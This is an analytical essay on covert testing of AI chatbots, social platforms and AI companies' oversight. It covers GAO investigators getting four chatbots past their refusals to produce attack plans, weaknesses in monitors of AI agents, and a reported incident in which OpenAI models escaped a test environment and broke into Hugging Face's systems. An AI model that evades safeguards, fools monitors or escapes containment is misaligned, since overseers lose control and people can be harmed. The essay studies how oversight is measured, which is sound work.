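Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could use commercially available AI for malicious purposes. In response, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 to see whether each would help a customer plan a violent attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

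Before the conversations began, the auditors picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, so nobody could accuse them of looking for weak targets. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios, an attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario to avoid giving a platform the scenario they thought it would handle worst.

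*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the rest of the procedure. The investigators opened individual accounts under the names of invented people who seemed to have limited knowledge of AI. They decided in advance to end each test when the platform had produced information that might be feasible, or after 24 working hours without any. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits.

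All four platforms refused the investigators' first requests, but the investigators got past the refusals with techniques that GAO calls common and did not publish. Each platform produced the information in under 12 hours, less than half the time allowed.

GAO then checked whether the information was "viable", meaning that someone could probably act on a plan based on it, though an attack might not succeed. The investigators consulted the commander of a bomb squad and an official from an association of electric companies, and they visited some of the places concerned. They did not build anything, and they acknowledged that they could not verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the checks also found factual errors in the information, but GAO did not consider them serious enough to change its verdict.

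These checks make GAO's result better supported than that of the grievance studies project, where specialists still disagree about whether some of the fake papers were bad. But GAO's experts knew, or could easily guess, that they were assessing a chatbot's output in a government investigation of misuse. GAO could have mixed in useless plans to see whether the experts rejected them.

### Safeguards that worked too late

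Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point. GAO lists refusals, removal of information and suspension of accounts. By Brinsa's account, one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after it ended. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or a malfunction.

A late suspension still stops the customer from asking for more, and a company that notices an apparent plot may be able to alert the police. But it cannot take back what the customer has already read or copied. Counting the suspension as a success would measure whether the company's staff or software eventually recognised the danger, but it matters more whether they recognised it in time.

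GAO could see only what an ordinary customer sees, though it also interviewed company officials. It had no internal records like the minutes that showed why one ethics board voted for the fake gel. The companies' internal logs might show when each system first flagged the account, whether a person looked at the alert and why nobody acted sooner. Without those logs, it is unclear whether the delay came from weak detection, a long queue of alerts or a deliberate policy of waiting for more evidence, each of which has a different remedy.

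Commentators disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, notes that the report describes safeguards that triggered and that investigators then circumvented, while Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said they "failed". Both descriptions are accurate, because a safeguard can trigger and still not stop the investigator. Similarly, if an airport scanner sounds an alarm and the tester still gets through with the weapon, the TSA counts a miss, although the alarm helps to explain where the screening broke down.

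### Three replies out of 325

OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. But GAO looked at the same kind of evidence and concluded that the platform had given its investigators enough to plan an attack.

OpenAI and GAO can both be right. One reason is that a small error rate adds up over a long conversation. If each reply has an independent chance e of breaking the policy, the chance that at least one of n replies does so is:

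1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.9%, a conversation of 100 replies has about a 60% chance of containing at least one bad reply, which may be all the customer needs. At 325 replies, the chance is about 95%. Real replies are not independent, since a persistent customer learns from each refusal, so the formula may well understate the risk.

The other reason is that acceptable parts can add up to an unacceptable whole. Suppose a company lets its staff buy anything under $100 without approval, and one employee makes fifty purchases of $99. An auditor who checks the receipts one at a time will find no violation, although the employee has spent $4,950 that nobody approved. A reviewer who grades a chatbot's replies one at a time can miss the same kind of problem. GAO's fake ethics board got through similarly because each office looked only at its own form.

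Readers can't tell which explanation matters more without the transcripts, which GAO had good reason to withhold. OpenAI also graded its own replies against its own policy. An independent expert cleared to read the transcripts could check both OpenAI's count and GAO's verdict.

The conversation is a better unit than the single request for measuring a safeguard meant to keep people from getting dangerous help. The whole account may be better still, since a customer can start a new conversation. A company that reports only the share of harmful requests its models refuse could report more than 99% even if every determined customer got the help they wanted.

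Judging whole conversations can also flag innocent people. GAO did not measure how often this would happen, because it sent no innocent requests. Suppose that one conversation in a million is part of a plot, and that a monitor catches every plot but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. For each plotter, it would also flag about 1,000 novelists, engineers, students and others with ordinary reasons for asking. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but not if it leads straight to a suspended account or a call to the police.

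### What four tests can establish

GAO tested each platform once and succeeded all four times. If the four platforms are treated as samples of a single kind of system, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 40% to 100%. For any one platform, a single success is compatible with a true rate as low as 2.5%. The tests show that an undercover customer could get this information from all four platforms, but not how often.

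The result is a rate per attempt, not per request, and each attempt could include hundreds of requests. The test is still fair, because someone planning an attack can be just as persistent.

Nobody can use the results to rank the companies either. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that GAO labelled the platforms A to D at random and did not reveal which was which. Even with the names, a comparison would be unsound because GAO used two different scenarios across the platforms. Withholding the names keeps the report from directing criminals to a particular product, but it also removes some of the pressure on each company to improve, since customers cannot tell which platform gave the more dangerous help. GAO did share its findings with the companies that asked.

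Government investigators posed as amateur customers, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with a user's experience. A researcher who wanted to know what real amateurs could do would have to recruit some and give them a harmless task of similar difficulty, under strict supervision.

GAO says that the information was not new, and that the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. But GAO did not measure how long the work takes without a chatbot, and Congress would have learned more about the added danger from that comparison. It would have required a second group of investigators with the same scenarios, the same time limit and only a search engine, and experts who graded the results without knowing which group had produced them. If the second group had taken 15 hours, the chatbots would have added little, but if it had produced nothing usable in 24 hours,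 the case for urgent action would be much stronger.

The tests are also partly out of date. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models or safeguards since the spring. About seven months passed between the choice of platforms in April and the public release of the results. A company can replace its main model in that time, so the results describe products that many customers no longer use.

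That is a good reason to repeat the tests, but not evidence that the new models would pass. GAO sent fictitious applicants to the insurance marketplace two years in a row, and it could repeat its chatbot tests too. If GAO has shown the companies exactly what its investigators typed, the companies may have blocked those requests without fixing the underlying weakness. A fair repeat would then need new requests of similar difficulty that no company had seen.

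### The companies' answers

In the replies Mascaro quotes, no company denied that the investigators got harmful material. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get such material, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", but said it could not verify GAO's findings. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" to make each new model safer.

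Anthropic's concession makes the main result less surprising, because its staff evidently expected that such a test could succeed. GAO added public evidence that all four leading platforms had the same weakness at the same time, and that a customer could exploit it within two working days, before any company closed the account. The evidence about account closures is harder to get in an agreed exercise, because a company that knows which accounts belong to the testers has no reason to suspend them.

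The Comptroller gave DCWP thirteen recommendations, and an auditor can later check whether the agency has carried them out. GAO's report ends with general observations and has no recommendations section, so there is no equivalent list for the AI companies. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be about the risks of AI.

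## Tests by insiders at Meta and proposals for AI laboratories

GAO's investigators could see only what a chatbot's customers see. In 2019 a researcher at Facebook, now Meta, ran a similar test but could also consult the company's records. The researcher opened an account for an invented woman called Carol Smith and noted what the site recommended to her.

### Carol Smith joins Facebook

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, explained the method in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). The test account had no friends and started with mainstream conservative interests. The researcher then clicked on whatever Facebook offered, followed the pages it suggested and joined the groups. In less than a week, Facebook was explicitly recommending QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in American public life, after earlier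 recommending material that hinted at it. CBS News reported in *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* that after a few days the account saw only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

Carol accepted every suggestion, and most people don't. Her account therefore shows where the software could lead a compliant user, not how many real users ended up there. But Haugen described three similar studies, which started from other interests:

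- An account in India that showed interest in the Hindu nationalist party was led towards content about ethnic violence.
- Another American account started slightly left of centre, to see how long Facebook would take to show it radical content.
- A different team followed up rumours that people interested in healthy eating were being shown material about anorexia.

According to Haugen, all four showed the same drift towards extremes. She blamed Facebook's practice of promoting whatever gets the most likes, comments and shares, saying that anger is easier to provoke than other emotions. The test accounts are good evidence of the drift but weaker evidence of its cause. To test the cause, a researcher would have to run identical accounts on two versions of the ranking software, one of which ignored likes and comments, and only Facebook could do that.

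An outsider could have created Carol's account but could not have checked the company's files on the groups it joined. The researcher found that Facebook had often deleted content from the administrators of the recommended pages and groups, and that the same people ran several of them. Some administrators had already lost other groups for coordinated deception. Facebook therefore needed to use its existing records when deciding what to recommend, rather than find a better way to detect these groups.

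Haugen also saw how the company weighed such findings at a weekly review meeting, where staff discussed the delay between a group's creation and Facebook's first assessment of its safety. She recalled that they judged aggressive action infeasible because it would slightly slow the growth of groups, though she was not sure what happened afterwards. A researcher on the company's "integrity" team, who resigned in August 2020, complained in a letter seen by CBS News that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising fixes.

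The public learned about Carol more than two years after the test, which the researcher had described in a July 2019 report. In 2021 Haugen's lawyers gave Congress thousands of pages of internal documents, and 17 American news organisations reviewed redacted copies. Facebook responded that the stories rested on a false premise, that it had spent $13 billion on safety, and that Haugen had leaked a "curated selection".

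The complaint about selection is reasonable, since a leaker decides what to copy, much as a hoaxer decides which acceptances to announce. It became easier to check in October 2023, when Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab put more than 800 of the documents into a searchable public archive, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Readers can see Carol's story in context, but only Meta knows what Haugen left out.

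### Forty-seven safety tools

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, ran a larger test after leaving the company. He recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens* that he began to look into how the company's safety tools actually worked. He tested them alone in March 2025 and again that summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which Fairplay and other child safety groups published in September 2025, gives the results.

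Meta's website listed 53 safety features for teenagers on Instagram. The testers left out four that were not mainly about safety and two that they could not test properly. To test the other 47, they set up accounts for invented teenagers, for parents supervising them, and for adults or other teenagers trying to reach them. They kept Instagram's default settings, as a parent handing over a new phone might, and recorded their screens.

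| Rating | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Works, but with serious limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Works as described | 8 (17%) |

In March an adult's account could send messages to a teenager who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. By the summer Meta seemed to have fixed this, but the testers saw no sign that it had blocked or deleted existing conversations. Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and those adults could then message them. In a test of the anti-bullying tools, one teenage account sent another an abusive message, and Instagram delivered it without a warning.

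Fairplay's 2025 press release, *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals*, called 64% of the tools ineffective. But Meta's list consisted of announcements, some of them years old, and nine of the tools rated red seemed to have been withdrawn. Of the other 38 tools, about 55% were rated red. (Fairplay's stated reasons account for only 29 of the 30 red ratings, so the share may be slightly lower.) Meta deserves criticism for advertising tools that no longer exist, but that is a different fault from running tools that don't work.

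The yellow ratings also mix two standards. A tool could be rated yellow because users had to switch it on, or because it reduced harm instead of preventing it, even if it did what Meta had promised. The testers acknowledge that they did not measure how often teenagers come to harm.

Meta rejected the findings. "This report repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens," it told the BBC, as quoted in Overturned's *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*. Béjar called the response predictable and said that Meta dismisses any study that doesn't fit the image it wants. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws on social media, so it had a reason to prefer bad results. Anyone with a few phones can repeat most of the tests, which is the best protection against bias. Other researchers did something similar on four platforms and reported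 that 51 of 86 child safety features (59%) were broken, missing or buried in settings, according to their summary published by the Social Science Research Council.

### What inside knowledge added

By 2025 Béjar had no access to Meta's systems, and he tested Instagram with the same access as any other user. But he still knew how the company thinks about safety, and he and his colleagues could draw on internal research that had since become public.

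That research helped the testers notice a missing tool. As early as 2012, Meta had found that the word "report" put young users off because they feared getting themselves or someone else into trouble. In another internal review, more than 90% of the comments that people had reported as bullying broke no rule. Teenagers therefore need a way to say that they have received an unwanted sexual message, whether or not it breaks a rule, and the testers concluded that Instagram had no effective one. Someone who only checked Meta's list of 53 features would have missed this gap, because the list contains only what Meta chose to build.

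Meta also estimated internally that fewer than 1% of users who have a harmful experience report it, and that 2% of those who report it get help. Together, these estimates imply that at most two in every 10,000 harmed users get help. Testers can use test accounts to find that the reporting form is awkward, but they need the company's own surveys and records to measure how many people give up on it.

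The Facebook researcher and Béjar both tested software. Neither test required anyone to deceive a colleague or measured whether Meta's employees would notice a dangerous change before approving it. AI companies need to know how well both their software and their employees perform, because they rely on software to monitor their AI agents and on people to judge what the software finds.

### Fifty transcripts a week

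AI agents now do much of the work inside the leading AI companies, including writing code and running experiments. AI monitors read the *transcripts* (records of what each agent did) and flag anything suspicious. People then review a small selection. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in November 2026, estimated the size of that selection from the companies' own disclosures.

At Anthropic, the monitors on the most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then review about 50 transcripts a week, or one in every 2,000 flagged and one in every one to two million overall. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the transcripts of internal coding agents go forward for review.

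Nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week, so reading only a tiny share is not a failure in itself. But oversight then depends on whether the monitors and filters select the right ones. Pistillo and colleagues call human reviewers the last line of defence against what the monitors miss. But Anthropic's reviewers choose from transcripts that a monitor has already flagged, so only a colleague who happened to read the agent's work could catch what the monitor missed.

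Companies have begun to test automated monitoring of AI agents. Apollo planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

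This finding concerns the people who review agents' work. It does not show whether employees have ever secretly tested the executives or committees that approve a model's release. A company might also have tested its reviewers without telling anyone, and would have little reason to publish a bad result.

### Planting known flaws

Pistillo and colleagues propose to close this gap by planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change that secretly lets an intruder in, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They want a US government body to develop a reporting standard that includes this miss rate. Apollo runs such tests for AI companies, so it could gain business from the standard, though that doesn't make the measurement less useful.

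They also suggest testing the people who make the largest decisions. Companies would keep some decisions for humans, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. An AI agent would occasionally send the decision makers a deliberately flawed proposal, and the company would record how often they rejected it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favour. That figure has to be compared with how often people would have chosen the same option unaided, since even random picks between two options would match the favoured one half the time.

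Because the executives would be the ones tested, the board or an outside assessor would have to authorise the test without telling them.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the fictitious weapons on airport X-ray screens as a precedent, along with the *proficiency testing* of clinical laboratories. US rules require these laboratories to process test samples alongside samples from real patients. The organiser of the test knows the correct results but does not disclose them. A laboratory that doesn't take part can face sanctions.

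The laboratory precedent is useful because the test is routine, has consequences and comes with a known right answer. Critics of the grievance studies project could fairly say that its papers lacked such an answer. But even technicians who don't know the answer may be able to tell which samples came from the organiser. If they can, the results may overstate how well they ordinarily perform, as the doctors' answers to vignettes did. An AI company that wanted to measure ordinary performance would have to make its planted flaws look like the rest of the agents' work.

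Pistillo and colleagues warn that even tests with seeded flaws probably overstate how much a company catches in real life, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. If a company misses 20% of the flaws in such a test, its real miss rate is therefore probably at least 20%.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plants 500 flaws in its agents' work over three months. The monitor flags 360 of them. An automated filter discards 60 of those flags and sends the other 300 to human reviewers, who recognise 240 flaws and dismiss 60 as harmless. Colleagues happen to notice 20 of the 140 flaws that the monitor did not flag.

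| What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|
| No monitor flagged it and nobody noticed it | 120 |
| The monitor flagged it, but the filter discarded the flag | 60 |
| The monitor flagged it, but a reviewer dismissed it | 60 |
| A person recognised it | 260 |

The miss rate is 120 out of 500, or 24%, if it counts only flaws that neither the monitor nor a person spotted. It is 240 out of 500, or 48%, if it counts every flaw that nobody stopped, including those that the monitor flagged and a reviewer then dismissed, which are still in the company's code. Pistillo and colleagues' description of their measure could fit either count, though the second fits their aim of including failures of human review. A reporting standard would have to specify one count, or each company could choose the one that gives it the lower miss rate.

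The breakdown also shows where to spend money. Retraining the reviewers could catch at most 60 more flaws, while a better monitor could catch up to 120 more.

The reviewers' own miss rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 25%. But running enough tests to get an estimate this precise changes the job the company set out to measure. If its reviewers normally read 50 transcripts a week, they would read 650 in three months. Adding 300 tests would increase their workload by almost half, and nearly a third of what they read would be tests, so they would soon learn to expect them.

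Five planted cases a week would be less obtrusive. That makes 65 in three months, and if the reviewers missed 13 of them, the interval would run from about 11% to 32%. The company could narrow it by continuing for a year, as long as the review process stayed much the same.

The company would also have difficulty getting planted flaws to the reviewers. If the filter passed on one flag in 2,000 at random, the same share that Anthropic's reviewers see, they would review an average of only 0.18 of the 360 flagged flaws. The company would have to plant flaws so serious that the filter ranked them highest, or insert cases directly into the reviewers' queue. Direct insertion tests the reviewers well but bypasses the monitor and the filter, which would need a separate test.

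Reviewers' suspicion could distort the result. Suppose they guessed that 100 of the 300 cases were tests and caught 95 of those, but caught only 145 of the 200 they took for real. Their miss rate would be 20% overall but 27.5% on the cases they took for real. The company could check for this by asking reviewers to mark any case they suspect is a test before it tells them the answer. Comparing suspected and unsuspected cases would still be imperfect, because the crudest flaws are both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to catch.

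None of these figures includes false alarms. To measure them, the company needs cases it knows are sound, and some of the ordinary transcripts in the queue may contain flaws that nobody has found. A second team would have to examine a sample of the transcripts closely, then count how many of the sound ones the reviewers had stopped.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. They also note that an incident could produce thousands of flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency. Testing reviewers with seeded flaws in a quiet month would not show how well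 they cope with such a surge.

### Assessors with desks and assessors who surprise

A company that plants flaws to test itself also chooses how hard they are to find and whether to publish the results. Outside assessors with employee-like access could make both choices more credibly. GovAI's September 2026 paper on these embedded assessments draws on two early trials.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The tester found weaknesses that the company had not known about. Some activity went unmonitored, and some monitors were easy to fool. METR's account does not mention any test of how human reviewers handled flagged activity.

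The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI systems to help read this material. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

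Both companies had agreed to these visits and knew when they would happen. GovAI also considers unannounced assessments, on a random day within an agreed period. Nuclear inspectors, drug regulators and British food hygiene officers already work this way. GovAI argues that assessors would be more likely to see normal conditions than a prepared display, and that they could check whether the findings of a planned visit still held between visits. It also argues that a company that might be inspected on any day has a reason to behave well every day.

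The last argument depends on repeated visits. Suppose a team skips a required safety check on 10 of the 60 working days in each quarter, but never when it expects visitors. An announced visit will find nothing. An assessor who arrives unannounced on one random working day each quarter, and always notices a skipped check, has a one in six chance of finding the problem on each visit and a 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, chance of finding it within a year. If the company keeps reliable logs of these checks, an assessor could find all ten lapses by reading the quarter's logs, whether or not the visit was announced.

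GovAI similarly says that surprise adds little if the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance. It also objects that a company needs time to vet assessors, issue laptops and arrange supervision. Staff would have to drop other work, and the company might need to pause a large training run. Because these assessments are voluntary, a company that dislikes surprise visits can refuse them.

GovAI therefore prefers assessors who stay on site permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Where that isn't yet possible, it recommends regular visits, with extra ones after an incident or a major change.

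Permanent access would remove most of the practical objections to surprise checks. Once assessors have been vetted and have laptops and desks, they could choose a team or a set of records at random each week without giving notice. They could also learn things that forms don't cover. GovAI notes that employees may tell an assessor who works nearby about worries they have not raised with their managers. This could give an outsider some of the knowledge that made the Facebook researcher's test informative. But employees may watch what they say or hold sensitive conversations where assessors can't hear them, and assessors who spend years among the same people may become reluctant to criticise them. GovAI suggests that people from the assessors' organisation who aren't based at the company should review the findings.

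The terms of access matter as much as the timing. GovAI recommends that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that companies be allowed to remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But it also mentions a clause that would let companies withdraw before publication, as a way to make them more willing to take part. This would bias the published record towards good results, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw. The agreed terms can also be narrowed during the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in METR's later assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. A planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

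Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised similar employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. As GovAI describes them, these commitments cover how much assessors may see and, at Anthropic, how long they may stay, but they don't include accepting unannounced visits or letting assessors plant flaws in the agents' work.

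## What unannounced checks find that agreed ones miss

The AI companies have agreed to host assessors but not to allow unannounced inspections. How much that matters depends on what unannounced inspections find that announced ones miss. Researchers in other fields have measured this, and their results vary widely.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, on dates arranged in advance, and reported the pollution readings to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close factories that broke the limits.

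The regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

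- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

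Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of factories. The engineers found readings in that range at 19%.

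The published estimates for all pollutants together also give the minimum share of violations that auditors missed under each system. Under the old system, for example, it was (44.3 − 15.5) / 44.3, or about 65%. The true share is higher if auditors also reported some violations that did not exist.

| | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to engineers | Violations missed, at least |
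|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 15.5% | 44.3% | 65% |
| New system | 33.1% | 38.5% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution for the factories in the new system. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

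Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because honest reports reduced pollution where factories had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

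### Four reforms at once

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to surprise, because every factory in the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. An auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

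Two findings hint that accuracy pay and rechecks each had an effect, though neither finding comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

The factories knew the audit dates, so they may also have misled honest auditors by running their filters for the day and switching them off afterwards. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, but the low fees and the cluster of readings just below the limit suggest that auditors invented much of the data. Factories under both systems knew the dates, so advance notice alone can't easily explain why reports were so much more accurate under the new system.

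In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

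### Evaluators who need to be invited back

AI evaluation has a similar conflict of interest. Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to retain an outside auditor every year but lets them choose the auditor. Even an evaluator that takes no payment may depend on a company for access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said of the companies, "you have to stay on their good side."

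GovAI recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the outcome. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator paid a flat fee still has a reason to be lenient if the company decides whether to hire it again. The Gujarat reform took that decision away from the factories. For AI, a regulator or a joint fund could collect fees from all developers, assign the evaluators, and send a second team to repeat a random sample of their evaluations.

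The shortage of qualified evaluators makes random assignment harder. Choosing at random among three organisations provides little protection if all three hope to work for the same companies, and each new team needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who need this kind of start-up time.

Rechecks are also a weaker deterrent when each evaluator has few clients. A Gujarati audit team could take on up to fifteen factories a year. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the team's chance of facing at least one was 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For an AI evaluator with four clients, it would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Raising the recheck rate to 50% would increase that to 94%.

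Rechecks by a second team would work best on factual claims, such as how many flagged transcripts people actually read or whether a reported test result can be reproduced. Like two honest engineers measuring the same chimney, both teams should get similar results on such claims. They may still disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, even if both are honest.

### Danish hospitals that were not expecting visitors

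*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a randomised trial at 23 public hospitals in Denmark, tested the effect of surprise alone. Every hospital received a date for a closing meeting between the inspectors and its managers, and expected the inspection to start two days before it. Inspectors came when expected at eleven hospitals and about three months early at the other twelve. They worked in pairs, a doctor with a nurse, and scored departments on 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety.

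Hospitals visited without notice failed 4.0% of the checks, and those given notice failed 3.5%. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.3 to 2.5), which rules out the five-point difference the researchers had expected. The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, because a difference of 2.5 points would mean that surprise visits found about 70% more failures.

The interval may also be too narrow. The trial produced 16,202 measurements, but results from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had planned for, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01. With about 704 measurements per hospital, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 703 × 0.11, or about 78. By this rough calculation, the trial provided as much information as 207 independent measurements.

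The main limitation is that the results were not published and could not affect a hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit had no formal incentive to prepare, and that some may have done nothing because they already resented the paperwork. If nobody prepares for announced visits, unannounced ones can't reveal much more. Hospitals might have prepared if their licences had been at stake.

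Denmark never adopted unannounced surveys for its public hospitals under this programme because it ended their mandatory accreditation in 2015, as *Accreditation as a management tool* explains. Australia, by contrast, required short-notice assessments at all public and private hospitals after its own trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

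### When surprise should matter

Surprise makes a much larger difference to hand-washing. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* matched 3,047 pairs of observations at a teaching hospital by occupation, department, time and place. Staff who knew someone was watching cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions when they should have, compared with 55% for staff who didn't know. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for doctors.

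To compare this with the Danish result, let v be the share of cases that normally break a rule, and f the share of those that people correct when they expect a check. A surprise check finds v, while an expected one finds v(1 − f). For hand-washing, v was 45% and the open check found 22%, so f was about 51%. In Denmark, v was 4.0% and the announced check found 3.5%, so f was about 12%, though the data are also compatible with an f of zero.

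People are most likely to put things right for an inspection when preparation is cheap, quick and temporary, and when the result matters to them. Hospital staff, for example, can clean their hands in seconds and go back to skipping it once the observer leaves. If preparation is expensive, many institutions won't bother, and if it is slow, they may not have time. If it makes a permanent improvement, such as properly trained nurses, the announced inspection has done some good.

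If reviewers at an AI company knew a check was coming, they could easily read flagged transcripts more carefully for a week, and a manager could put the most diligent reviewer on duty. An assessor who wants to see how carefully reviewers normally read should therefore come unannounced.

Withholding the date of an inspection is not enough if people can guess it. American nursing homes get no notice of their roughly annual inspections, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduced staffing and care after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die during the period of reduced care.

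Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. In their model, making the timing unpredictable would save 10% more, or about 89 lives, without any extra inspections. They would expect the same gain from 10% more inspections on the current schedule. A steady, moderate risk of inspection produces more effort on average than a risk concentrated in a few months. However, some homes would go longer between inspections, so regulators would have 2.7% less information in an average week.

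An assessor who visits an AI company once a quarter should not always wait until the last month. A new random draw each week would keep each team's chance of a visit steady, even if it sometimes sent the assessor back to a team they had just visited.

### The covert tests side by side

The tests of institutions in the table were all covert to at least some of the people whose work they examined.

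| Who tested | Who knew | What the testers sent or used | Trials | Result | Weakness found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, insurance marketplace | Nobody who handled the cases | Invented applicants | 20 | 18 still had cover in September | Approval without real proof of income | Officials ended one lenient enrolment route |
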